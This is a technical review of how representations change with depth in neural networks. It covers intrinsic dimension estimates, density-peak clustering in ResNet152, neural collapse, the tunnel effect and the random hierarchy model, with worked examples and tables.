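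We can test this reply with a small example. Suppose 500 points are scattered at random over a strip 1,000 units long and 1 unit wide. The strip is a surface, so its true dimension is 2. But the points are about 2 units apart along its length, which is more than the strip's width, so most neighbours lie to the left or right and the points look as if they lie on a line. Dividing the length by 1,000 turns the strip into a square. This map is linear, and it is Lipschitz with $L = 1$ because it never increases a distance.

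| Points | Region | Typical distance to the nearest neighbour | TwoNN estimate, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 by 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 500 | 1 by 1 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 1,000 by 1 | 0.02 | 2 |

The estimate for the strip is not exactly 1 because some pairs of points are closer together than the strip is wide. Comparing the 16th neighbour with the 8th gives almost exactly 1. The map raises the estimate, although the true dimension is 2 before and after.

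Ansuini and colleagues checked their estimates by repeating them on smaller random subsets, because a well-defined dimension should barely change. This check would be misleading on the strip, because the estimate settles at 1 as the number of points falls.

The reply is partly right, because at a spacing of 2 units the strip varies mainly in one direction and the square varies equally in two. An estimate at a finite scale roughly counts the directions in which the data spread out further than the distance between neighbours. This count is a property of the layer, and it can be compared across layers if the images are the same.

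However, this fact does not by itself support the usual interpretation. The map from strip to square loses no information, because multiplying the length by 1,000 undoes the division, so an unrestricted linear classifier can do equally well on either version. The estimate also rises from 1.4 to 2 regardless of what the two directions represent. If the length of the strip is brightness and the width separates cats from dogs, the map shrinks a nuisance. If these roles are swapped, the map shrinks the useful difference and makes the nuisance relatively larger.

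Adding random brightness to MNIST images lowered their estimated dimension from 13 to 3, even though it gave the images one more way to vary. As with the strip, the data was stretched so far in one direction that each image's nearest neighbours were mostly those of similar brightness, and the differences in shape between digits became the strip's narrow width. A network can reverse this with filters whose weights add up to zero. For example, a filter with weights of 1 and −1 on two pixels gives the same output when 100 is added to both. If every filter in the first layer were like this, the layer would remove brightness, which would lower the true dimension but raise the estimate.

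The experiment therefore supports Ansuini and colleagues' explanation of the rise as a possible mechanism, but it doesn't show that brightness causes the rise in the large ImageNet networks. The curve also doesn't show whether a layer deletes brightness or only shrinks it.

### What the estimates follow

Schulte and Rügamer examined whether changes in the distances between points could explain the rise in estimated dimension. If every point's two nearest neighbours were at distances of 1.0 and 1.1, the estimate would be 10.5. If both distances grew by 1, to 2.0 and 2.1, their ratio would move closer to 1 and the estimate would almost double, to 20.5. In the early layers of the language models they studied, the distances to near and far neighbours did grow by similar amounts, because the representation vectors grew longer. In convolutional networks the vectors became shorter with depth, but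 the distances to the first five neighbours again rose and fell together. The number of units in a layer was not the main cause, since it was the same in every layer of the language models, and in the convolutional networks its curve had a different shape from that of the estimates.

This hardly explains anything, since TwoNN is calculated only from the ratio of distances. Their second finding is more informative. They centred the activations, calculated the share of the total variance along each principal direction and took the entropy of these shares. This is the matrix-based entropy again, with inner products in place of a Gaussian kernel, and it is high if the variance is spread evenly over many directions. It is practically 0 bits for the strip, where one direction has a million times the variance of the other, and 1 bit for the square. No theorem prevents this entropy from rising with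 depth. In convolutional networks, vision transformers and language models, it followed curves very similar to those of the estimated dimension. Schulte and Rügamer proposed reading the dimension estimates as a sign of how widely the variance is spread.

Two results from 2019 suggest that entropy and estimated dimension can rise and fall together without one determining the other. Ansuini and colleagues generated artificial points with the same variances and correlations as the last hidden layer of VGG-16, and therefore the same eigenvalues, but without its curved structure. The TwoNN estimate for these points was about a hundred times higher. They also found that a dimension based on PCA had much the same curve across the layers of trained and untrained versions of VGG-16, whereas the TwoNN curves were very different. Computing the entropy for untrained networks, with the same images, would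 help test how closely entropy and estimated dimension are related.

The shape of the curve is easier to reproduce than its height. In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) used simulations to correct for underestimation of intrinsic dimension. They generated points in balls of each dimension from 1 to 400 and looked for the dimension whose neighbour distances and angles best matched those in a layer. The dimension rose and then fell in AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, whether they estimated it with their preferred version of this method, TwoNN or a third estimator.

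At the peak, their preferred version estimated the dimension at 115 to 248, depending on the network. A version that also had to match the average angle between neighbours estimated 17 to 37 for the same activations. The average angle is sensitive to differences in the representations' lengths. In a simulation with a true dimension of 70 and points of very unequal length, the version that matched the angle estimated 23, and the version that ignored it estimated 67. This favours the higher estimates, but the true dimension of a real layer is unknown. Huang and colleagues accepted the Lipschitz argument and treated their curves as descriptions of geometry, not as counts of dimensions.

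### Low dimension and accuracy

The correlation of 0.94 suggests that a lower dimension in the last hidden layer makes a network better at recognising new images, but it comes from only 14 networks in three families, and the more accurate ones also differed in depth and design. Within the ResNet family the correlation was 0.99, based on only five networks.

Doimo looked for the same relationship between dimension and accuracy within a single network, ResNet152. He estimated the dimension at the output separately for 895 classes, each with 1,300 training images. The values ranged from 13 to 29 but were almost unrelated to how accurately the network classified each class. A low dimension may distinguish better architectures without explaining why any particular image is easy to recognise.

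Intrinsic dimension can also be too low. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (Dong, Adhikari and colleagues, 2025) studied networks that predict several numbers at once, such as the forces at the joints of a simulated robot. For one robot with eight joint forces, the correct outputs had an estimated dimension of 7.4. Networks whose last hidden layer had a lower dimension than the correct outputs tended to do worse on new data, and among these networks a higher dimension went with better results. When the layer's dimension was above that of the correct outputs, lowering it helped only if the data were scarce or noisy.

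The output is a linear function of the last hidden layer, so by the Lipschitz theorem it cannot have more dimensions than that layer. A network whose outputs must vary in seven independent ways therefore needs at least seven dimensions in its last hidden layer. A classifier needs far fewer, because it should give the same answer for every image of a class. The low dimension of an image classifier's last hidden layer thus fits its task, and need not be a general sign of good representations.

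### The peak as an abstraction phase

Schulte and Rügamer write that researchers interpret a rise and fall in dimension as the emergence of abstraction. One example they cite is *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, a 2025 paper on language models by Emily Cheng and colleagues.

A language model has a finite vocabulary, so its possible inputs can be listed, and each layer maps them to separate points. Schulte and Rügamer proved that the true dimension of such a set is zero at every layer. The peak is therefore not a peak in true dimension. Because true dimension can't distinguish one layer from another, any interesting claim about a language model's dimension must concern a finite scale. At a finite scale, a peak means that the representations of different texts are spread over many directions. This could happen because the model has extracted abstract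 properties of the texts, or because it has added specific details that tell them apart. Schulte and Rügamer favour something closer to the second explanation, because the model has to combine the last word with its particular context to predict the next word.

For image classifiers, by contrast, researchers including Doimo have usually suggested that the most abstract content is in the layers where the dimension is low. Doimo's best example is the largest version of iGPT, which predicts pixels much as a language model predicts words. Its dimension peaks twice, and linear probes for ImageNet classes do best in the middle of the network, around the dip between the peaks. If we judge abstraction by how easily the class can be read out, this network is most abstract there.

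In VGG-16, the peak also comes too early to reflect object categories. *Prune and distill* (Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues, 2022) measured how much information each unit's activation carries about the image patch it responds to, using 1,500 ImageNet photographs and 250 units from each convolutional layer.

| Property of the image | Information in single units of the trained VGG-16 |
|---|---|
| Brightness | Falls throughout, with a large loss in the first layers |
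| Contrast | Peaks in the third convolutional layer |
| Direction of the main edge | Peaks in the fifth |
| Corners | Peaks in the fifth, then falls more slowly |
| Object category | Low for the first half of the network, then rises to the output |

Huang and colleagues found that dimension peaks at the second pooling step of VGG-16, after the fourth convolutional layer. At that depth, single units carry a lot of information about contrast and edges but little about categories. Linear classifiers trained on each layer's units also improved mainly in the second half of the network. If VGG-16 has an abstraction phase, it comes while the dimension is falling.

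Muratore and colleagues tested whether training causes the loss of low-level information by keeping the trained weights in the first few layers and using random weights in the rest. Brightness information stayed higher than in the fully trained network, and contrast information grew through the random convolutional layers instead of falling, so the later layers of the trained network actively reduce both. This supports the idea that early layers discard brightness information, but the same layers also build up information about edges and corners, so pruning alone can't explain the rise in dimension. The measurements also cover single units, and a property that is hard to read from one unit may still be available from many units together.

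The same study found a similar rise and fall in the visual cortex of rats, where the estimated dimension increased from the first to the third of four areas and was lower in the fourth. Earlier recordings had shown that information about brightness and contrast declines across the same areas. The dimension estimates for rats come from the same method as those for networks, so they have the same ambiguity.

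Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *Pre-processing and Compression*, trained six convolutional networks on two-class problems from four sets of everyday images and seven sets of medical scans. On average, intrinsic dimension peaked 57% of the way through the network for everyday images and 35% for medical ones. They inferred from the earlier peak that medical diagnosis relies on less abstract features, which the network can prepare sooner.

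The individual datasets don't fit this well. The peak came at 40% for ImageNet, brain scans, chest X-rays, and X-rays of bones and joints, but at 65% for knee X-rays and 77% for photographs of house numbers. Recognising a digit seems unlikely to require more abstract features than recognising an animal. The height of the peak had a clearer pattern. It was about twice the estimated dimension of the raw images, with a correlation of 0.89 across datasets, so much of the difference between curves may come from the images themselves.

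Konz and Mazurowski suggested testing their interpretation more directly by training networks to recognise increasingly broad categories and checking whether the peak moves to a deeper layer. Keeping the images the same and changing only the labels would rule out differences between datasets as an explanation.

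## How images group by class as depth increases

Intrinsic dimension depends on how far apart neighbouring images are, but not on which images they are, so it can't show whether a layer places images of dogs near each other. Doimo and colleagues examined which images were neighbours in a ResNet152 trained on ImageNet, using 90,000 images, 300 from each of 300 classes.

### Neighbours of the same class

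Neighbourhood overlap compares the neighbours that an image has in two layers. If $N_l(i)$ is the set of the $k$ images closest to image $i$ in layer $l$, the overlap between layers $l$ and $m$ is the average share of neighbours that the two layers have in common:

$$\chi^{l,m} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|N_l(i) \cap N_m(i)|}{k}.$$

Replacing $N_m(i)$ with all the images in the same class as $i$ gives the overlap with the labels. Doimo and colleagues set $k$ to 30, so a beagle image with three other beagle images among its 30 nearest neighbours scores 0.1. A random arrangement would score about 0.003, because only 299 of the other 89,999 images are of beagles.

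The label overlap was 0.10 at layer 142, then rose to 0.72 within about nine layers. Between the first layer and layer 142, about 95% of the neighbours stayed the same from one layer to the next, and it took 20 to 30 layers to replace half of them. Just after layer 142, a single layer replaced 45%. Other ResNets and VGG networks showed the same late rise in label overlap.

### Peaks of density

Neighbourhood overlap with the labels can only detect groups that somebody has already labelled. Doimo and colleagues therefore also looked for regions where images crowd together, without using the labels. The method has four steps:

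1. Estimate the density around each image from the distance to its $k$-th neighbour and the layer's intrinsic dimension.
2. Call an image a peak if it has a higher density than all its neighbours and isn't itself a neighbour of any denser image.
3. Link every other image to its nearest neighbour of higher density. Following the links uphill leads each image to one peak, and the images that reach the same peak form a group.
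4. Find the densest point on the border between two groups, called the saddle. If a peak is not clearly denser than the saddle, merge the groups.

With 30 neighbours and the confidence level that Doimo used in his thesis, a peak has to be about 3.2 times as dense as the saddle to count as separate. The main peaks in ResNet152 were:

| Layer | Main peaks | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 2 | Roughly, light images and dark images |
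| 34 | 1 | All images |
| 97 to 142 | 2 | Mostly animals, and mostly man-made objects |
| 145 | Several | Groups of related classes, such as arachnids, cars, or Samoyeds with similar dogs |
| 148 | Many | Some broader groups, such as birds or ships, and some single classes, such as piggy banks |
| 152 | About one per class | Single classes |

This order follows ImageNet's hierarchy, a tree whose largest divisions are animals and man-made objects and whose lowest branches are the classes. Traces of the hierarchy remain at the output. Doimo and colleagues built a tree from the final density peaks for animals by joining them in order of the density of the saddles between them. The tree separated mammals from other animals, then dogs, birds, reptiles and insects, with similar dog breeds closest together.

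The input and layer 97 both have two main peaks, but the peaks divide the images by brightness at the input and into animals and objects at layer 97. A count of peaks would not show this difference. It is visible only because the method produces groups of actual photographs, which people can inspect and compare with any set of labels. The method is therefore better evidence about semantic content than mutual information or intrinsic dimension, which each provide a single number per layer.

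The two large peaks only partly match the hierarchy's division into animals and objects. Their adjusted Rand index was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is a random grouping and 1 is a perfect match. For two groups of equal size, that corresponds to about 73% of images on the correct side, compared with 50% by chance. The groups also don't show why the network put the images together. Animals often stand on grass and objects often stand indoors, so backgrounds could account for part of the division.

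The number of peaks also depends on the method. Doimo found 49 peaks at the input instead of four when using a density estimator that chooses a different number of neighbours for each image, though most of the peaks contained only a few images. In VGG19, one pooling step moved two large groups closer together without mixing their members, and the method merged them into one. The disappearance of the light and dark peaks by layer 34 is therefore weak evidence that the network has discarded brightness. It is weaker still because intrinsic dimension is highest at that layer and a few plain images, such as dots on uniform backgrounds, are among the nearest neighbours of most other images. One such image was among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 others.

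The late division into classes comes from training. In an untrained ResNet152, Doimo found far fewer peaks after layer 142 than in the trained network, and more than 85% of the images were in groups of over 1,000.

### A more gradual change in a vision transformer

Doimo repeated the analysis on a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and lets each patch use information from all the others. The transformer's label overlap had reached about 0.4 halfway through its 24 blocks, levelled off near 0.58 between blocks 15 and 19, and ended at 0.75. Peaks for single classes appeared in the middle of the network, while tens of thousands of other images were still in one large, mixed group. The progression from general to specific groups was therefore less orderly than in ResNet152, although two groups made up mostly of animals formed early.

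Doimo suggested two reasons for the difference. Each transformer block contains several nonlinear steps, so even a middle block comes after much processing. The estimated intrinsic dimension was also lower, which makes it easier for peaks to pass the test for being separate. Because of this second reason, the number of peaks is not directly comparable between architectures.

At layer 20 of iGPT, which trains without labels, about 35% of an image's neighbours belonged to its class. This neighbourhood overlap was almost as high as at the output of AlexNet. But the density peaks had essentially no relation to the classes in any layer, so images of a class can be close together without forming their own density peak.

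### A steady rate of separation

A late jump is hard to reconcile with a result from smaller networks. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, measured how much the classes blur together at each layer, which they called separation fuzziness:

$$D = \mathrm{Tr}(SS_w\, SS_b^{+}).$$

The matrix $SS_w$ describes how images vary around the average of their own class, and $SS_b$ describes how the class averages vary around the overall average. The plus sign stands for a pseudo-inverse, which replaces the inverse when a matrix has none. In one dimension, $D$ is the variance within classes divided by the variance between them.

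He and Su found that each layer reduced the fuzziness by roughly the same factor $\rho$, so that after $l$ layers

$$D_l \approx \rho^l D_0.$$

In a 20-layer network trained on FashionMNIST, $\rho$ was 0.818, so each layer removed about 18% of the remaining fuzziness $D$. The fuzziness halved every 3.45 layers and fell to about 2% of its initial value after 19 layers. Across nine networks with 4, 8 or 20 layers, the correlation between layer number and the logarithm of $D$ was between −0.997 and −1.

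He and Su measured fuzziness on the training images, and it fell at a steady rate with depth only after long training. In an untrained network, it could even rise. Their law failed without batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. In a ResNet, the law held between blocks but not between single layers. It did not seem to hold in the language model BERT.

Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, found that just as many networks break the law as follow it. They varied the strength of the nonlinearity and the amount of randomness in training, for instance from dropout or small batches. With strong nonlinearity and little randomness, most of the separation between classes happened in the late layers. More randomness spread the separation evenly across layers, and still more shifted it to the early layers. A chain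 of blocks joined by springs, with friction in place of nonlinearity and random shaking in place of training randomness, reproduced all three patterns. On MNIST, the most accurate networks tended to separate classes at an even rate across layers, but the same architecture could produce any of the three patterns.

*The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) proves that classes separate at a steady rate or faster in certain networks without nonlinearities. But it uses a different measure, the total variance within classes divided by the total variance between them. Shi and colleagues used the logarithm of this ratio. If lighting varies along one axis and the animal along another, dividing the values on the lighting axis by 10 lowers the ratio, although a linear classifier can still separate cats from dogs just as well. He and Su's fuzziness hardly changes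 under linear transformations like this, so the proof does not explain their law. According to *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026), it is still an open question how depth, width and data shape the separation across layers.

### How one change can be both gradual and sudden

In Doimo's own measurements on ResNet152, linear probes for the 300 classes improved at an almost constant rate with depth, while the density peaks matched the classes only near the end of the network. A simple example shows how both can be true. Suppose the images of two equally common classes lie along a line, each class follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each layer doubles the distance between the two averages.

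| Distance between averages | Variance within classes divided by variance between them | Accuracy of the best linear classifier | Peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 60% | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 69% | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 84% | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 98% | 2 |
| 8 | 0.06 | Almost 100% | 2 |

The variance ratio falls by a factor of four at every layer, as it must under a steady law, and accuracy improves step by step. But the sum of two equal bell curves has a single peak until their means are more than two standard deviations apart. At four standard deviations, each peak is 3.7 times as dense as the dip between them, just enough to pass Doimo's test. The second peak therefore appears all at once, even though every layer reduces the variance ratio by the same factor.

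Neighbourhood overlap has a similar threshold because there are so many classes. For each beagle in the set of 90,000 images, there are 299 other beagles and 89,700 images of other things. Suppose 10% of those other images, or 8,970, are mixed evenly among the beagles. Then only about 3% of a beagle's neighbours are beagles. If the next layers reduce the share of other images tenfold each time, to 1% and then 0.1%, the overlap rises suddenly to 25% and then 77%.

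Doimo and colleagues attributed the sharp transition to the complexity of ImageNet, since the overlap rose more smoothly on CIFAR-10. The number of classes may explain part of the difference. With ten equally common classes, the same shares of 10%, 1% and 0.1% would give overlaps of 53%, 92% and 99%, so most of the rise would come earlier.

The result also depends on the scale of the comparison. Linear CKA measures how similar the overall arrangement of images is in two layers, and it depends mostly on large distances. In ResNet152, the linear CKA between each layer and the output rose steadily from the early layers. A version of CKA that counts only very close images rose late and abruptly, as neighbourhood overlap did. According to Doimo, this is because the broad arrangement, such as animals on one side and objects on the other, forms first, and the arrangement of close neighbours forms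 last.

ResNet152 may not separate the classes at a constant rate. The sudden replacement of 45% of neighbours in one layer suggests a real change, though it happens at the start of the network's last group of blocks, where the feature maps also shrink. A sharp change at one layer is not enough to show that a concept first appears there.

### Neural collapse

If training continues after a network already classifies every training image correctly, the classes keep tightening. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied VGG, ResNet and DenseNet classifiers on seven datasets and found four changes in the last hidden layer, which they called neural collapse:

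- The images of each class converge on a single point, the class average.
- The class averages become equally long and equally far apart, measured from the overall average.
- The final classifier's weights for each class line up with that class's average.
- The network's decision becomes a choice of the nearest class average.

With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class averages approaches $-1/(C-1)$. Three class averages form an equilateral triangle, four form a tetrahedron, and with ten classes every cosine is about −0.11.

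Complete collapse would erase the semantic hierarchy, because all classes would be equally far apart. ResNet152 may have kept its hierarchy partly because it had not reached this stage. When Doimo trained the same architecture, training accuracy ended at about 77%, whereas Papyan and colleagues put the start of collapse on ImageNet at 99.6%. A network that fits its labels better might therefore show less of the tree of animals at the output.

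Papyan and colleagues measured collapse on training images and found that accuracy on new images and resistance to small malicious changes in the input improved over the same period. But *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports a "failure of test collapse" in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. Measurements on training images can therefore overstate how tightly a network groups images of the same class. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that earlier layers also collapse, though less strongly.

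### The tunnel effect

In some networks, many of the later layers do little except tighten the clusters. Masarczyk and colleagues called these layers the tunnel and the earlier ones the extractor. They placed the start of the tunnel at the layer where a linear probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy. On CIFAR-10, this was layer 4 of 13 in a fully connected network, layer 7 of 19 in a VGG and layer 20 of 34 in a ResNet. Adding layers to the fully connected network only made the tunnel longer.

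Inside the VGG's tunnel, the representations of images in the same class moved closer together, and the class averages moved apart. The number of directions in which the representations varied appreciably fell to about ten, the number of classes. Linear probes had shown that accuracy barely rose on the trained classes through these layers and fell on classes from another dataset.

Masarczyk and colleagues also tested whether the tunnel is specific to the classes it was trained on. They trained a VGG-19 on five classes of CIFAR-10, then on the other five, and combined the early layers from one stage with the tunnel from the other. Accuracy on the first five classes was 92.0% with the original tunnel and 92.5% with the tunnel from the second stage. These late layers therefore probably don't compute concepts specific to the classes. They do contribute to performance, since resetting their weights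 to the values before training made the network much worse.

After the second stage, accuracy on the first five classes fell to about 51%. Retraining only a linear classifier on the tunnel's output raised it to 56%, but a linear classifier on the extractor's output reached 74%. The early layers still held usable information about the first five classes, but the tunnel made much of it inaccessible to a linear classifier.

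This kind of compression is abstraction only in a narrow sense, and "specialisation" would be a better word for it. It makes a layer less sensitive to differences within the trained classes, such as a dog's breed or pose, which may matter for another task. If it ends in complete collapse, it also removes the semantic hierarchy. The definition of collapse doesn't require the classes to be meaningful, since a network that had memorised random labels could also place each arbitrary group at its own point.

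Not all networks have a tunnel. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, trained 64 networks and 8,604 linear probes. They scored each network by dividing its probe accuracy on unfamiliar datasets at the last hidden layer by its accuracy at the best layer, so 100% means the late layers do no harm. The tunnel was strong in 39 networks, which scored below 80%, and practically absent in four. Training on randomly cropped and flipped images raised the average score from 64% to 78%, and more classes and larger images also raised it. Among the widely used networks they tested that were trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, only ResNet-50 had a tunnel.

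They also criticised how Masarczyk and colleagues located its start. In one VGG-style network trained on 32-by-32-pixel images, transfer to other datasets began to decline at layer 9, while accuracy on the trained classes kept improving and did not reach 95% of its final value until layer 14.

### Tight clusters and information about the input

Binned estimates of the information a layer holds about the input fall as clusters tighten, because they measure clustering. In *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) tested whether layers with tighter clusters do hold less information. They used about 500 trained models, covering eight architectures and five datasets. All the networks contained random noise, which keeps the mutual information finite.

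In half of the experiments, the networks learned how much noise to add to a layer, and the researchers varied how strongly training favoured accuracy over low information. In the other half, the networks used Gaussian dropout of fixed strength, and the researchers rewarded or penalised tight clusters. To measure how loose the clusters were, they took each pair of classes and divided the variances within the two classes by the squared distance between the class averages.

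Information about the input and looseness of the clusters had a rank correlation of −0.75 on the training data in the first group and −0.46 in the second. Networks with tighter clusters therefore tended to hold more information about the input, the opposite of what we would expect if clustering meant losing information. The relation was also unstable, with correlations of −0.54, 0.27 and 0.37 in three sets of dropout networks.

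A toy model explains how this can happen. An encoder places the images of a class around the class average with variance $\sigma_z^2$ along each of two axes, then adds noise with variance $\sigma_n^2$. The information that the result $Z$ carries about the image $X$, beyond its label $Y$, is

$$I(X;Z \mid Y) = \log_2\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_z^2}{\sigma_n^2}\right).$$

The information depends on the ratio of the two variances, but the looseness of the cluster depends on their sum. If the class averages are typically one or two units apart, four choices of variance give these results:

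| Spread of the images, $\sigma_z^2$ | Noise, $\sigma_n^2$ | Information beyond the label | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 bit | Loose |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 bit | Tight |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 6.7 bits | Tight |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 bits | Loose |

Information falls as the clusters tighten if the noise stays fixed and the encoder draws the images together, as Goldfeld and colleagues had observed. It also falls when the noise grows and the spread stays fixed, but then the clusters loosen. In the first group of experiments, the training objective lowered information mainly by increasing the noise, so the negative correlation there reflects how the researchers produced the variation.

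Adilova and colleagues suspect that how well a network generalises influences both quantities, but left this for future work. They also compared trained networks at a single layer, not successive layers of one network. Even so, the toy model applies to any layer with noise. If the spread and the noise shrink by the same factor from one layer to the next, the clusters tighten while the information stays the same.

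## Tests on data whose hierarchy is known

The density peaks in ResNet152 partly followed ImageNet's tree of classes, but that tree covers only whole objects. Photographs have no agreed list of levels below the class label (fur could be one level above edges or three), so researchers cannot use them to check whether a measure that changes with depth follows a real hierarchy. Synthetic data allows this check because researchers define the hierarchy themselves and then look for it in the layers.

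### The random hierarchy model

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, introduced the random hierarchy model, a family of classification tasks with a known hierarchy. Each class label expands into $s$ high-level features, each of these expands into $s$ lower-level features, and so on for $L$ levels. Every label and feature has $m$ interchangeable expansions, called synonyms. The researchers draw the expansion rules at random once and then keep them fixed. No two features share an expansion, so a string of symbols can have at most one label.

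A small instance has two levels, with expansions of length two and two synonyms each:

| Symbol | Expands into |
|---|---|
| Cat | PQ or RP |
| Dog | QR or PP |
| P | ab or ca |
| Q | bb or ac |
| R | cb or ba |

The label "cat" can expand to PQ and then to abbb. Each class has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 strings, so 16 of the 81 possible four-letter strings have a label. Replacing both pairs in abbb with their synonyms gives caac, which differs in all four letters but is still labeled "cat". Changing only the third letter gives abab, which is labeled "dog". Similarity is therefore a poor guide to whether two strings share a label, and a network has to learn which pairs are synonyms.

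### Which layers ignore which synonyms

To measure this, Cagnetta and colleagues swapped synonyms at one level and recorded how far each layer's representation moved. A level-1 swap replaces every pair of letters with a synonym, and a level-2 swap replaces PQ with RP, or QR with PP. The sensitivity of layer $k$ to swaps at level $l$ is

$$S_{k,l} = \frac{\langle\lVert f_k(x) - f_k(P_l x)\rVert^2\rangle}{\langle\lVert f_k(x) - f_k(y)\rVert^2\rangle},$$

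where $f_k(x)$ is the layer's representation of string $x$, $P_l x$ is the string after the swap, $y$ is another random string, and the brackets are averages. A value of 0 means that the layer ignores the swap. A value of 1 means that the swap moves the representation as far as an unrelated string would.

An ideal network for the cat and dog strings would first replace each pair of letters with its high-level feature, and then replace the pair of features with the class. If every symbol has its own unit at each position, and a level-2 swap also picks new letters at random, the sensitivities are:

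| What the layer represents | Level-1 swap | Level-2 swap |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| High-level features | 0 | 1.6 |
| Class | 0 | 0 |

Some values exceed 1 because a swap can change every symbol, whereas two random strings usually have some symbols in common.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network on a larger instance with three levels, pairs at each level, eight classes, eight features per level and eight synonyms. The trained network showed the same pattern, but one layer later. Each layer ignored swaps at every level numbered below it, so the second layer ignored level-1 swaps and the third ignored swaps at levels 1 and 2.

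The delay occurs because merging synonyms takes a nonlinear step and a second layer. A first-layer filter covers one pair of symbols and has 16 weights, one for each of the eight symbols in each position. To give the same response to all eight synonyms of every feature, it would have to satisfy 8 × 7 = 56 equations. In general, only a filter that responds identically to every pair, and so cannot tell features apart, satisfies them all.

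In this network, a depth trend follows a known hierarchy, but the design partly fixed the order of the levels. The researchers had matched the filters to the tree, so that a first-layer unit received two symbols, a second-layer unit four and a third-layer unit all eight. A unit could recognise a feature only if it received all of the feature's symbols. The invariance to the swaps came from training, and with too few examples the layers remained sensitive to them.

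### How many examples it takes

Sensitivity to synonyms and errors on new strings both dropped at about the same number of training examples:

$$P^* \approx n_c\, m^L,$$

where $n_c$ is the number of classes. For the larger instance this is 8 × 8³ = 4,096 examples, out of 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, possible strings. Networks with only two layers needed a number of examples proportional to the total.

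Deep networks can learn from so few examples because any two synonyms occur equally often with a given label. In the small instance, only cats begin with cb or ba, only dogs begin with bb or ac, and both classes begin equally often with ab or ca. These frequencies are enough to sort the six pairs into three groups of synonyms.

In the larger instance, 512 sequences of rules lead from a class to a pair at a given position, and there are 64 possible pairs, so each pair arises from about eight sequences. That count varies randomly by about $1/\sqrt{8}$, or 35%, and this variation is the signal that distinguishes one group of synonyms from another. A training set of $P$ examples contains about $P/512$ with a given class and a given pair, so the sampling noise is about $1/\sqrt{P/512}$. The noise equals the signal when $P$ is 4,096.

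The researchers also built a version in which every pair occurred equally often in every class. Deep networks did little better than chance on this version, even after training on more than 90% of all strings. This supports the proposed mechanism, although *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) describes the original formula as a conjecture based on numerical results and heuristic arguments.

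### A steady fall in dimension

Cagnetta and colleagues also estimated the dimension of each layer by measuring how quickly the distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks as the number of points grows, rather than by using TwoNN. With ten times as many points, the distance falls to a tenth of its original value if the data are one-dimensional, but only to about 79% if they are ten-dimensional.

In a network trained on one dataset with a three-level hierarchy, the dimension of the representations fell at every layer, without the early rise seen in ImageNet networks. The researchers attributed the difference to the absence of spurious or noisy directions.

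The steady fall in dimension is consistent with the network merging synonyms, since eight pairs that share a feature end up with nearly the same representation. But merging arbitrary groups of eight pairs could produce a similar fall. As in language models, the true dimension is zero in every layer, so the fall appears only when dimension is measured at a finite scale.

### When the highest level is in the middle

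The trend across layers is different in a network trained to predict the next symbol, because its output is at the bottom of the hierarchy, while a classifier's is at the top. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, built pairs of artificial languages that shared the upper levels of a random hierarchy but had different rules and symbols in the lower ones. They trained eight-layer transformers on both languages. They compared the representations of translated sentences by testing whether sentences close together in one language were also close together in the other.

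The similarity was low near the input, highest in the middle layers and low again near the output. This pattern arises because the best possible method for this task works up the tree from the symbols seen so far to the shared features, then back down to the next symbol. Doshi and colleagues found a similar curve for English and Polish sentences in the language model OLMo-3-7B. Linear probes for object classes also did best in the middle layers of iGPT, an image network that predicts pixels. The last layers therefore hold the highest level of the hierarchy only if the task requires it.

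### Readouts that transfer

Other synthetic datasets have no tree but vary a few known factors, such as shape and colour. Researchers can use them to test abstraction in the sense of whether a readout transfers to new conditions. Bernardi and colleagues defined two scores for this.

Suppose the conditions are the handwritten digits 1 to 8. There are 35 ways to split them into two groups of four, and each split is a variable that a network might represent. To test the split between odd and even digits, we might train a linear classifier to separate 1, 3 and 5 from 2, 4 and 6, then test whether it separates 7 from 8. The cross-condition generalisation performance is the accuracy on the left-out digits, averaged over the possible choices of which digits to leave out. Chance is 50%.

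The parallelism score measures the geometry directly by pairing each digit in one group with a digit in the other and comparing the differences between their average representations. The score is high if these differences point in the same direction. Bernardi and colleagues report the highest score over all possible pairings. For two factors with two values each, the parallelism score corresponds to the abstraction score $\alpha$ that Yang and colleagues use.

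Bernardi and colleagues tested both scores on a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained to report whether a digit was odd or even and whether it was greater than 4. In the second hidden layer, linear classifiers trained on all eight digits could read all 35 splits almost perfectly. Only the two splits that the network had learned to report transferred to new digits significantly better than in a random arrangement. Results from an ordinary probe would have suggested that the network also represented the other 33 splits, which had no role in its task.

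Their recordings from monkeys contain a similar case. Just after a picture appeared, a linear decoder could use the activity of neurons in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex to identify which of two sets of rules applied, with about 90% accuracy. On conditions absent from its training, the decoder's accuracy was at chance.

Parallelism may also predict how well a whole network handles new combinations. *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (2025) reports that models with higher parallelism scores tended to recognise shapes better outside their training distribution. But a statistical property of the training data was related to both, so parallelism might not be the cause.

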